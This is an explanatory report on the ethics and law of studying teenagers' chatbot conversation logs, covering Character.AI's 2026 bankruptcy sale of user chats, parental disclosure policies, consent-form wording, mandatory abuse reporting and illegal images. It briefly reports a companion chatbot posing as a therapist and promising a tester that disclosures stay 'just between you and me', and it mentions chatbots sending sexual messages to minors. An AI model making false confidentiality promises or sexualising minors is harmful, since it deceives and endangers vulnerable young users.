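Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of substantially all of its assets, which included its users' conversations. Thirty-nine states, the District of Columbia and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases wanted a privacy ombudsman to examine whether, and under what conditions, the company could sell user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company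 argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and that the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

In November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed a day earlier and bid $10 million. The contract depended on a court order that would let the company transfer the chats to the buyer without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

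Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) puts the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The company stored each chat with the user's profile, IP address and, for users it had flagged, a risk score. Under the terms proposed at that stage, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. In that policy, Character.AI had assured users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

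Some of the chatbots had also promised confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and told the tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me." A 14-year-old who had been confiding in the same character for months might well have believed this, even though an adult might know to discount it.

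The terms for minors changed after the auction. Character.AI stated that no accounts of users under 18, or the data associated with them, would go to the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated December 2, puts the winning bid at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the technology, excluding chat histories. Character.AI rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer, arguing that the new owner would keep running the platform and users would need their old chats. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

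The exclusion improves on the November terms, but it may not cover everything that minors wrote. It only works if the company knows who is under 18, and The Record reports Kentucky's allegation that children could easily get around the platform's age restriction by entering a false birthday. An account that a 13-year-old opened with an adult's birth year would presumably go to the buyer with the rest.

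Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, so most of the relevant chats are probably at least a year old. Everyone who was 17 then has since turned 18. The company's statement refers to the accounts of "under-18 users" and does not mention chats that current adults wrote when they were younger. The states had asked for more, arguing in a filing quoted by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that state law bars the sale of chats "created when they were minors," whatever the user's age now.

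The announcement also leaves open what will happen to the data that the buyer doesn't get. Deleting it would be safest for most of the teenagers, but it would also destroy evidence of how a companion chatbot treated minors. Before deleting it, the company should tell the teenagers and give them time to export their conversations.

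## What researchers tell parents

A parent who lets their teenager join a study of chat logs may expect to see the conversations, or at least to hear about anything alarming in them. A teenager who expects researchers to share this with their parents will probably withhold the most sensitive conversations or stay out of the study. Researchers therefore need to decide before recruitment what they will tell parents, and give parents and teenagers the same explanation.

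Many teenagers are reluctant to join research that involves their parents. Smith, Lipson and colleagues (2021), in *Online Methods in Adolescent Self-Injury Research*, cite a survey in which only 35% of 15- to 17-year-olds were willing to do so. In that survey, reported in *Parental consent* (Cavazos-Rehg, Min and colleagues, 2020), 166 teenagers explained why they would not, or might not, let researchers contact a parent about an eating disorder study. A third wanted privacy, 23% thought their parents did not understand mental health or the teenager's own problem, and 20% worried about how their parents would react.

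Leaving the subject out of the forms doesn't solve the problem. Teenagers interviewed for *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* said that not knowing what doctors must tell parents made people their age hold back. According to *A Matter of Trust*, young patients have some idea that confidentiality has limits but are unsure which topics a doctor may raise with their parents. Even a brief conversation about these limits appears to make them more willing to talk.

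### Where the 1% and 8% come from

The most striking evidence, mentioned earlier, comes from *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003). In that study, 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when researchers said they would share information with parents. *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students* (Howard, Lothen-Kline and Boekeloo, 2004), by three members of the same team, appears to describe the same project.

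Researchers enrolling young people in a long-term randomized trial noticed that a small but significant number had answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts. The trial's ethics committees decided that the researchers had to break confidentiality. The researchers then changed the consent form to say they would do so whenever a participant reported suicidal thoughts. After the change, significantly fewer participants reported them.

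The researchers compared answers from before and after a new form and did not assign the two wordings at random. Later recruits may have differed from earlier ones, which could explain some of the gap, but it would take a large difference to explain all of it. The committees also overrode a promise after participants had relied on it, which is a good reason to settle the exceptions before anyone enrolls.

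The new form described a specific exception for suicidal thoughts. It did not offer parents access to everything their child had written, so the result should concern even researchers who plan to tell parents very little.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 teenagers in a study have suicidal thoughts. If the figures carried over exactly, researchers who promised confidentiality would hear from all 80 and could offer each a call with a counselor. Researchers who gave the warning would hear from 10 and contact 10 families. Even if every family contacted got help, more teenagers would get help under the promise as long as more than one in eight accepted the call. But some of the 80 might be in immediate danger and refuse the call, and the researchers would have promised not to tell anyone.

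A true experiment found a smaller effect. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports on 562 pupils at three California high schools, who were randomly assigned to hear a recording of an appointment with a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or didn't mention it. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Fewer pupils would return to the doctor who stated conditions (62%) than to the one who promised complete confidentiality (72%). The pupils were imagining an appointment, however, and had nothing at stake.

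Warnings probably don't affect all teenagers equally. In interviews for *Considerations of Privacy and Confidentiality in Developing a Clinical Support Tool*, many adolescents who had never smoked said they would answer questions about tobacco honestly anywhere, because they had "nothing to hide." Several thought classmates who used tobacco might hesitate. A warning could therefore leave most of a dataset unchanged but remove many of the disclosures the researchers were looking for.

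A warning can't change what teenagers have already written in chat logs, so its effect in a donation study would appear as removed conversations and refusals to take part. If researchers are also collecting new conversations, a teenager can move the sensitive ones to another app, and the log will make their conversations look calmer than they are.

### When teenagers want an adult to know

Many teenagers want researchers to act when someone is in serious danger. Fisher, Higgins-D'Alessandro and colleagues (1996), in *Referring and Reporting Research Participants at Risk*, asked 147 urban pupils in grades 7, 9 and 11 what a researcher should do on discovering that a participant was in trouble. The pupils judged three options: keeping the problem confidential, telling a parent or another concerned adult, and helping the participant seek help. The problems were substance abuse, child maltreatment,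 life-threatening behavior, delinquency and shyness.

The adolescents favored confidentiality for problems they considered mild and for those where an adult finding out might make things worse. For maltreatment and threats of suicide, they disapproved of confidentiality and wanted the researcher to tell an adult. Students in every grade favored helping participants seek help themselves, whatever the problem.

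These answers are compatible with the 1% and 8%. Fisher and colleagues asked what researchers should do about a participant in trouble, while the young people in the trial were deciding what to reveal about themselves. A 15-year-old can believe that an adult should hear about a suicide threat and still answer no on their own questionnaire. The trial's rule also covered any report of suicidal thoughts, a lower threshold than a threat.

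For *Conducting Risky Research with Teens*, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) had 20 adolescents aged 12 to 18 help design two kinds of study of online risk, one using diaries and the other using participants' social media records. They also interviewed 13 of the teenagers' parents. The teenagers wanted to share their experiences and benefit society, but they feared getting in trouble. Parents wanted researchers to tackle what they saw as a common problem among teenagers. Both groups worried about the privacy of what participants would disclose, and thought a trusting relationship with the researcher would help.

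Both also thought researchers could pass on the important details of a risk to parents, counselors or the police and help arrange support. Some wanted researchers to advise teenagers directly. Most research teams offer much less than this, and a team that analyzes chat logs a year later couldn't provide this help. The sample was small, and the families were discussing a hypothetical study. They might feel differently about a researcher who had just read the teenager's own messages.

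How the researcher tells a parent also matters. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* found that the most common barrier to telling a health care provider was fear that the provider would tell a parent. Adolescents whose provider had broken confidentiality without involving them thought they were less likely to disclose in the future. This is only a correlation, and providers may have acted alone more often in the worst crises. But involving the teenager usually has few drawbacks, and it fits the preference for self-referral that Fisher and colleagues found.

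### What parents know and what they want to see

Parents often give permission without knowing much about what is in the logs. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions in teenagers' Reddit forums with 139 posts in parents' forums.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
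| Use for romantic or sexual interaction | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice what is visible from outside a conversation. A parent can notice hours of late-night use without reading anything, and sexual messages stand out in the log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary, so parents tend to miss it. In the parents' posts, 39% described restricting use and 37% described supervising it, but only 3% described using the chatbot with the child.

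The explanation is plausible, but other things could produce the same pattern. The parents and teenagers were not from the same families, and parents may be more likely to post after discovering something shocking. The sample is also small, since 47% of the 139 posts from parents' forums is only about 65 posts. Still, researchers should mention emotional conversations on the permission form, including conversations about the family, because these may surprise parents more than the sexual ones.

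In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked parents more directly what they wanted to see. They showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 invented exchanges, each with one question from a child and one reply. Most of the parents wanted an immediate alert when their child raised a sensitive or potentially concerning topic.

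Parents were concerned about a broad range of topics. In one exchange, a child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better, and it was unclear whether the child understood the danger. A parent who wants an alert about that will expect researchers studying chat logs to contact them about far more than emergencies. These parents were discussing controls for a product at home, so they might expect less from researchers, but a permission form should say plainly that the study is not a monitoring service.

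### Three policies for the same log

Researchers could let parents see everything, tell them nothing, or tell them only about dangers that the forms define in advance. Some studies come close to each of these.

*Protective and Risk Factors for Suicidal Behaviour in Self-Declared LGBTIQ+ Adolescents* describes a study that let parents request specific information about their children's results, a step toward full access. By contrast, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, enrolled 154 Americans aged 13 to 17 on the adolescents' own consent, to learn why some hide suicidal thoughts from family and friends. Asking parents first would have defeated much of the purpose. *The Association of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury with Quality of Life and Mental Disorders* describes a Hungarian study of psychiatric inpatients in which the researchers worked with coded data. When an interview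 indicated a suicide risk, they identified the participant, told both the adolescent and the parents, and referred the adolescent for care.

The table applies the three policies to three hypothetical teenagers.

| The teenager | Parents see everything | Parents hear nothing | Parents hear of defined dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses their sexual orientation with a chatbot | Parents learn something the teenager may have chosen not to tell them | It stays private | It stays private |
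| Uses drugs | Parents may help or punish | Researchers can offer the teenager a service, but parents can't help | It stays private unless the teenager's life is in danger |
| Is planning suicide | Parents can act, if the teenager donates the conversation and they read it in time | Researchers can offer help, but nobody at home knows to keep watch | Parents learn of the danger, if the teenager donates the conversation and researchers read it in time |

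The teenager who discusses sexual orientation has the most to lose from full parental access and no obvious benefit from it. A policy of telling parents only about defined dangers protects this teenager only if the definition is narrow. If the form lets researchers report "anything concerning", the outcome depends on who reads the log. Even a narrow policy fails if the permission form reveals the teenager's orientation, which Smith and colleagues warn can happen when a study recruits LGBTQ+ adolescents.

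Drug use is the hardest case. Many parents would want to know that their 14-year-old was using drugs regularly, and some could get the teenager into treatment. Others would punish the teenager, who would then hide it better. A workable rule is to tell parents when the teenager's life is in danger, though this will leave some parents unaware of a serious problem. In other cases, researchers can refer the teenager to a confidential service, since many American states let minors get treatment for drug use without a parent's consent.

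A promise to tell parents nothing is very hard to defend when a teenager is planning suicide, and the pupils Fisher and colleagues questioned would have opposed it. Giving parents full access to the logs can also fail to protect a teenager, because one who knows that a parent will read a conversation can remove it before donating the log. A policy of telling parents only about defined dangers has the same weakness. Researchers might reduce it by setting the threshold at a current plan or intention, so that a passing suicidal thought doesn't lead to a call home. Nobody seems to have tested whether teenagers would then disclose more.

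Ruiz-Canela and colleagues point out that telling parents can increase the risk to a teenager whose distress began at home, and accept that researchers could then leave the parents out. The team would need another adult or an emergency service to contact instead. In other cases, researchers can tell a parent about the danger but not the reason for it. If a teenager is suicidal because of a secret about their sexuality, the researcher can say that the teenager needs help tonight without explaining why or handing over the chat log.

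The defined-danger policy seems the best of the three for most chat log studies. Researchers should offer the teenager help first when there is time, and include the teenager in any conversation with a parent. The data will probably be missing some conversations about suicide as a result, and researchers should say so when they publish.

### What parents can legally demand

The Common Rule and Subpart D give parents who permit a child to enroll no general right to inspect the data researchers collect. Other laws may give them that right, depending on who holds the records.

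In American schools, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect the education records of a child under 18. Chat logs that a school keeps, or that researchers keep for it, might count as education records. A university team that collects logs independently is in a stronger position to refuse a parent's request to see them. At a hospital, the federal health privacy rules usually let parents see a minor's medical record. Exceptions include some care that the minor can lawfully consent to alone and cases where the parent has agreed to confidentiality between the minor and the provider. Hospital researchers should therefore keep chat logs out of the medical record.

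State law can also give parents a claim to the data, which may be why Meta's Instagram pilot let parents request study data only in Florida and Texas. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, the right of access belongs to the young person, although a parent can sometimes use it on a child's behalf. The British data protection regulator advises organizations to respond directly to a child who is mature enough to understand the right. In any of these places, a parent in a custody dispute might ask a court for the logs. Researchers can promise a teenager that the team won't volunteer the logs to parents, but they can't honestly promise that no parent will ever obtain them.

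Researchers owe parents an accurate description of the study, although American courts have not always enforced this. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues describe a survey of first, third and fifth graders in California that included sexually explicit questions. The school asked parents for permission without mentioning those questions. Several parents sued and lost, in the district court and on appeal. The rulings left them little recourse beyond leaving the public schools or seeking political change.

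A vague consent form may be legally safe, but it gives parents little basis for a decision. Researchers studying chat logs can tell every parent that teenagers' conversations may include sexual content, drug use and self-harm. Because this sentence is the same on every form, it reveals nothing about a particular child.

### Telling parents by accident

Researchers can keep every promise on the consent form and still reveal a teenager's private information to parents through an email or a payment. Thompson, Mercado and colleagues tried to prevent this when they surveyed female patients aged 14 to 25 at a Florida clinic for *Novel Interventions and Assessments Using Patient Portals in Adolescent Research* (2018). Some of the patients had received a long-acting contraceptive, and asking their parents for permission could have revealed it.

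With a waiver from the ethics committee, the clinic sent invitations through an online portal that parents couldn't open unless the patient wanted them to. The survey was anonymous, and participants gave an email address for their $5 gift card on a separate website. Of the 257 patients selected, about a quarter read at least one message, but only three completed the survey. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the topic, the length of the survey or the number of clicks may have put people off. The privacy measures are still worth copying, but other researchers will probably need to make the survey easier to reach.

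A chat log study has more ways to give a teenager away, because it involves a large file and several contacts. Researchers can take some simple precautions:

- Ask the teenager which email address or phone number a parent can't read, and whether anyone else uses the device.
- Use a neutral sender name and subject line, since a message may appear on a locked screen or in a shared inbox.
- Keep the subject of the study out of calendar invitations and the web address of the upload page, which may stay in a shared browser's history.
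- Let the teenager choose how to receive payment. A bank transfer may appear on a statement that a parent sees, and a gift card sent to a family email account can reveal the study's name.
- Ask about monitoring apps, which might record what the teenager types to the researchers.

If a parent knows that the team is holding follow-up interviews only with teenagers who discussed drugs, an invitation reveals what was in their child's log. Inviting some other participants at random would make an invitation much less revealing.

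### Wording for the two forms

The parent and the teenager should each see both clauses, so that neither suspects the researchers of promising the other something different. The wording below is suggested for a study that collects past conversations. An ethics committee and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law, including any duty to report abuse.

For the parent's form:

> We will not show you your teenager's conversations or tell you what they discussed. By signing, you agree not to ask us for this information. Teenagers talk to chatbots about many private things, including sex, drugs, self-harm and their families. We tell every parent this, and it does not mean we know anything about your child. If we read something that makes us think your teenager's life or someone else's is in danger now, we will contact you, or another adult if contacting you could make things worse. We will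 explain the danger but will not normally share the conversation. The law may also require us to report abuse or hand over records. We do not read conversations as your teenager writes them, and we may miss signs of danger, so not hearing from us does not mean that all is well.

For the teenager's form:

> We will not show your conversations to your parents or tell them what you talked about. This includes anything you said about your sexuality, relationships, drug use or family. If we read something that makes us think your life or someone else's is in danger now, we will tell an adult who can help, usually a parent. We will try to talk to you first, so that you can tell them yourself or help us decide what to say. If telling a parent would put you at risk, you can tell us and we will look for someone else. We may also have to report abuse or hand over records if the law requires it. You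 can remove any conversation before you share the file, and you do not have to tell us why.

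## Reports the law requires: child abuse and illegal sexual images

Researchers can promise not to show a teenager's conversations to parents, but they can't promise to keep everything they read confidential. The law requires some people, called mandated reporters, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and some members of a research team may be mandated reporters without knowing it. Abuse laws often don't cover suicidal thoughts or threats against other people, so researchers need a separate plan for those. Sexual images of minors pose a different problem because a researcher can commit a crime simply by keeping one.

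### Who has to report

Every US state has a law requiring some people to report suspected child abuse. According to the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal summary of the laws in force that May, about 46 states list the professions that must report. Health care workers are on the list in 46 states, school staff in 44, social workers in 41 and mental health professionals in 38. Only 11 states list people who work at universities, and Iowa's law covers only community college instructors. About 17 states require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. In the rest, people outside the listed professions may report but don't have to.

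These counts are only a starting point, because Florida is not among the 17 even though the Florida Statutes' *Required reports of child abuse, abandonment, or neglect* (2023) imposes the duty on any person. The table compares Florida's law with Oregon's and California's. It draws on the University of Oregon's *Q&A* on reporting for Oregon and the 2020 version of the California Penal Code's *Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act* for California.

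| State | Who on a university team must report | What triggers the duty | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Psychologists and other listed professionals. University staff who regularly work with children, but only for abuse on university premises or at its activities | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion gained through their work | By phone as soon as practicable, in writing within 36 hours |
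| Florida | Everyone | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | Immediately |
| Oregon | All university employees, including student workers | Reasonable cause to believe that a child they come into contact with has suffered abuse, or that a person they come into contact with has abused a child | Immediately, even if they learn of it off duty |

Suppose a doctoral student with a scholarship and no university job reads in a chat log that a parent is hurting a 14-year-old at home. In Florida, the student must report it. In Oregon, the student has no legal duty to report it, but a supervisor employed by the university may have one. In California, the student probably has no duty either, but a licensed psychologist leading the study probably does.

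Universities add their own rules. The University of Oregon expects volunteers and students it doesn't employ to tell a supervisor, although the law doesn't require them to report. Texas Tech University's *Abuse and Neglect* page requires all employees and students to report. Ethics committees generally don't decide who must report or which events must be reported. According to the University of Washington's *Mandatory State Reporting Guidance*, its committee reviews what participants are told about reporting but doesn't advise on either question. A consent form can't override a legal duty to report.

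Whether telling a superior is enough depends on the state. In California it isn't, and no supervisor may stop an employee from reporting. In nine other states, a staff member tells the head of the institution, who must then make the report. If a team has members in several states who will read logs, a lawyer should review the list of members before anyone opens a log.

### How much suspicion is enough

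Most states set the threshold for reporting at suspicion or a reason to believe. California's law defines reasonable suspicion more fully than most. It must be "objectively reasonable for a person to entertain a suspicion", based on facts that could lead a reasonable person in the same position, drawing on their training, to suspect abuse. The reporter doesn't need certainty or medical evidence, but general unease about a family, without supporting facts, would not be enough.

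Failure to report can carry severe penalties. The Children's Bureau's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019) found that about 49 states penalized it, usually as a misdemeanor. Where reporting laws specified the penalty, jail terms ranged from 30 days to five years and fines from $300 to $10,000. California's ordinary maximum was six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In Florida, a knowing and willful failure to report was a felony.

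People who report in good faith face much less legal risk. According to the Children's Bureau's *Immunity for Persons Who Report Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), every state gives them some form of immunity, even if investigators can't fully substantiate the allegation. A researcher in doubt therefore has a strong personal incentive to report, while the family suffers most of the harm if the report is mistaken. This is a good reason to leave the decision to someone trained in child protection rather than to whichever team member is most anxious.

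It can be hard to tell when a reporting deadline begins for a team holding thousands of unread pages. California's 36-hour deadline runs from when the reporter receives the information, and the duty to report depends on knowing about or observing a child. Holding an unread file probably doesn't start the 36 hours. It is less clear whether having a list of passages that software has flagged as possible abuse does, and a team would find it hard to justify leaving such a list unread over a long weekend. The team should run the software only when someone qualified is available to read the results.

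### When researchers have never met the child

Legislators wrote these laws mainly for adults who see children, such as teachers and doctors. New York's duty arises when a child, parent or other responsible person "comes before" the reporter, according to guidance from the City University of New York (CUNY). Oregon's arises when the reporter comes into contact with the child or the abuser. The Illinois researchers met each young person on a video call, so they would have struggled to argue that there was no contact. A researcher who receives coded text from a company may have a better argument, although there is little to indicate how a court would treat it. Florida's law has no contact requirement.

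Researchers may still have a duty to report when they don't know the participant's name. Under Oregon State University's guidance on mandatory reporting in research, the lead researcher should contact the authorities anyway and let them decide whether they can act. With chat logs they sometimes could, since a company can often link a conversation to an account.

### Four kinds of passage

The clearest case for a report is a teenager who tells a chatbot, not as part of a story, that an adult at home is hurting them. This normally meets the reporting threshold, even if the teenager later takes it back. Researchers should rely on what the teenager wrote and give little weight to the chatbot's replies, because the chatbot has no independent information about the family and may have introduced the idea of abuse itself.

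Role-play is harder to judge. Violence is common in teenagers' role-play, and a character's abuse doesn't by itself mean that the teenager has been abused. But some young people may find it easier to describe their own experience through a character. Whoever reads the transcript should look for connections to real life, such as a character who has the teenager's own school or family, or the same events in a conversation outside the story. Without any connections, a report would rest on little more than the story's subject, but if there are several, the suspicion remains even if the text is called fiction.

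A chatbot's own sexual messages to a minor usually do not have to be reported as child abuse, because these laws cover what people do to children. Researchers could still report them to the company or a regulator. If an adult seems to have written the messages, abuse law may well apply.

Teenagers also describe what is happening to friends. The laws in California and Florida protect any child, so the friend doesn't have to be a participant. A secondhand account is weaker evidence, but it can still justify a report if it identifies the friend and gives specific details. If the participant gives only a first name, researchers may need to ask who the friend is, or tell the agency how little they know. The friend will not have read any consent form, which makes it more important to pass on only what the agency needs.

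Whether researchers must report past abuse depends heavily on the state. Oregon sets no time limit. A guide from the Global Early Adolescent Study, an international research project, warns that Maryland requires reports of past abuse even if the victim is now an adult. A 17-year-old who describes abuse at age 9 is still a minor, and the abuser may have access to other children. The teenager's own wishes should count for much more when the abuse happened long ago, the teenager is safe and the law leaves researchers a choice.

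Researchers also need to distinguish abuse from other illegal behavior. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues point out in *Researching the (Potentially) Sexually Explicit Material of a Minor* that a duty to report abuse is not necessarily a duty to report crime. A teenager who buys drugs has broken the law, but that alone doesn't suggest anyone has abused them.

### An ambiguous case

Suppose a California team is reading logs from a 15-year-old. In a long fantasy role-play, the teenager's character describes physical abuse by a guardian. A research assistant first marks it as fiction. Further on, in two conversations outside the story, the teenager asks how to explain an injury to a teacher and writes that a stepfather has been violent at home. The newest message is five weeks old. The lead researcher is a licensed psychologist. The team could proceed as follows:

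1. **Within the hour.** The assistant takes the passages to the psychologist and doesn't circulate them to the rest of the team.
2. **The decision.** The psychologist reads the passages together. The role-play alone would not justify a report, and the injury could have an innocent explanation. But the message about the stepfather describes the teenager's own home and fits the other two passages. That is enough for reasonable suspicion, so the psychologist decides to report.
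3. **Advice.** The psychologist calls the university's lawyer to check the procedure. If the case were less clear, the psychologist could also ask the child protection agency whether to report, as the University of Oregon advises its own staff to do. Neither call removes the psychologist's duty.
4. **The teenager.** The psychologist calls that afternoon on a number the teenager has said is private, and first asks whether it is safe to talk. The psychologist explains what the team read and why it must make a report, and asks what might make things worse at home. The psychologist does not press for details, because the teenager will have to tell the story again later.
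5. **The report.** The psychologist phones the agency the same day, whether or not the teenager has answered, and sends the written report within 36 hours. If the teenager has said that it was all invented, the report includes this.
6. **The parents.** The team doesn't contact them, since this could alert the stepfather. It asks the agency who should speak to the other parent, and when.
7. **The ethics committee.** The team informs the committee after making the report, so that the committee's procedures don't cause a delay.

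Telling the teenager before reporting warns them and lets them describe risks that the agency should know about. The call is to inform them, not to ask permission, because they can't waive the psychologist's legal duty to report. If someone at home might be listening, or the danger is immediate, the psychologist should report first and ask the agency how to reach the teenager safely.

Without the two conversations outside the story, the team should not make a report. A second trained reader should check the passage, and the team should keep a short note of its reasons. In Florida, the assistant would also have a personal duty to report and could not leave the decision to the psychologist.

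### Other countries

British Columbia law requires researchers to report abuse of anyone under 19. *Evaluating methamphetamine use and risks of injection initiation among street youth* describes a study there that asked young people about childhood abuse. The consent form explained the duty to report, and participants could skip those questions. When someone under 19 disclosed abuse, the interviewers tried to report it with the participant's full knowledge and consent. A team reading old chat logs cannot warn participants just before a disclosure, so it has to warn them before they upload the logs.

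India requires every adult to report child sexual abuse, according to *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting laws and psychotherapy. The review says that some adolescents there avoid sexual health and counseling services because they fear a report to the police.

British researchers have traditionally had more discretion. *Disclosure of non-recent (historic) childhood sexual abuse* criticizes a British ethics committee for suggesting that researchers had a duty to report old abuse. It argues that researchers should generally respect the participant's decision, and consider breaking confidentiality only if there is clear evidence of a current risk. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included a new duty to report child sexual abuse in England. The duty is aimed at people who work with children in certain roles, so it may not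 cover a researcher who only reads logs, but it could cover one who also works with children.

Some countries may exempt a study from mandatory reporting. Johnston, Sass and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring Inclusion of Adolescent Key Populations at Higher Risk of HIV Exposure*, advise survey teams to consider whether reporting duties will lead adolescents to refuse or withhold answers. They add that a waiver may be possible only through a national ethics board or a senior child protection authority. An American university's ethics committee cannot waive a state's reporting law.

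### What the Instagram team told its donors

Razi and colleagues had to deal with both abuse and illegal images because donors uploaded private messages, photos and videos. They told donors that they were mandated reporters. If they reasonably suspected that a child had been abused, neglected or threatened with harm in Florida, they would contact the Florida Abuse Hotline, where a counselor would decide whether the information met the legal criteria for an investigation.

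Naming the hotline was useful because it showed donors who would receive a report. But the project recruited from across the United States, and the Florida hotline normally passes information to another state when the abuse happened there and neither the child nor the alleged abuser lives in Florida. A national chat log study should explain this, so that a teenager in Ohio doesn't think the researchers' promises apply only in Florida.

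The team told donors to remove nude images of minors, gave them detailed instructions for doing so, and said that it would have to report any child pornography to the authorities. It also had a procedure for reporting any clear example that researchers still found.

### Why researchers can't keep illegal images

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child pornography, which it defines as visual depictions of people under 18 engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Not every nude picture meets this definition, but researchers should not rely on their own judgment about which ones do. The law can apply even when the teenager in the picture took it. Neither the teenager's agreement nor a parent's permission is a defense, and an ethics committee can't authorize possession.

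These laws have no general exemption for research. Courts have upheld them because each image is a lasting record of a child's abuse, and its circulation harms the child again. An exemption could also give other people an excuse to collect such material. Federal law offers a narrow defense to someone with fewer than three images who promptly and in good faith destroys them, or reports them to the police and gives the police access. The person must not keep a copy or let anyone else see them. This defense could protect a researcher who accidentally finds one image, but not a team that built a dataset.

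A reader who finds such an image should stop, leave the file where it is and call the lawyer named in the study's plan, who can restrict access and contact the police. The reader should not send the image to a colleague for a second opinion, though that would be sensible with ambiguous text. Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child pornography to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. The lawyer should determine whether that duty covers a university's donation site before the study opens.

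### Images in a chat log export

A ChatGPT export includes uploaded files, so it could contain a picture of the teenager's own body or one that a classmate sent. Exports from other services may include images the chatbot generated during role-play. Some teenagers also use AI tools to create fake nude pictures of people they know.

AI-generated images can be as illegal as photographs. The federal definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images made without any real child. Congress responded the next year with narrower laws, one of which covers obscene drawings and cartoons of child sexual abuse. Many states have since changed their laws to deal with AI. A researcher often can't tell whether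 a realistic picture includes a real child, so the only safe approach is to treat it as illegal.

The federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions but not text, so a sexual role-play written by a 15-year-old and a chatbot does not count, however explicit it is. Text can still break obscenity law, although such prosecutions are rare, and it can be evidence that an adult has abused or solicited a child. But with strong security, researchers in the United States can generally study sexual text from minors, even though they could not keep equivalent pictures.

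Other countries set different limits. Canadian law covers some written material, but it allows a defense for acts that have a legitimate purpose related to science, medicine, education or art and pose no undue risk of harm to minors. British law covers realistic computer-made images as well as photographs, and allows a defense to possession for a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v. DPP* (2000), a case against a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could qualify but said courts should be skeptical of the claim.

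In November 2025 the British government also announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection groups to test whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Without authorization, a tester who produced such an image could be committing a crime. The plan concerns tests of models and would not permit a university to collect such images from teenagers' logs.

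For most chat log studies, the best solution is to leave every image out of the upload. Software on the teenager's device could do this automatically and record only that an image was there and when it was sent. Researchers would lose some evidence, including about what pictures chatbots produce for minors, but they could still read the surrounding conversation. Automatic filtering is also safer than relying on teenagers to find each picture. A donation site should not invite teenagers to risk prosecution. Ghosh and colleagues ask whether sending an image from a phone to a research server could itself count as distribution, and they point out that teenagers too can be prosecuted for sharing sexual pictures.

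The instructions should tell teenagers to leave images out of the donated copy but not to erase the originals, which may be evidence if someone has exploited the teenager. They could also mention Take It Down, a free service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It helps people remove sexual images of themselves as minors from participating websites without sending the images to anyone.

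### Protection against candor

Fear of a report keeps some young people from telling adults about abuse. For *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in one Northeastern state who had survived sexual assault as adolescents. Mandatory reporting had deterred 16 of them from seeking formal help and would have deterred two more. The sample was small and the interviews were about seeking help, but a teenager faces a similar risk with a research team that must report. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research*, some participants were also reluctant to disclose information because they feared researchers would pass it on.

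Resnik and Randall (2017), in *Reporting Suspected Abuse or Neglect in Research Involving Children*, cite studies in which telling parents about reporting duties did not undermine recruitment. This doesn't show that the young people who enrolled were as open as they would otherwise have been. Donors may remove conversations about home, so researchers should treat any count of abuse in the logs as a minimum.

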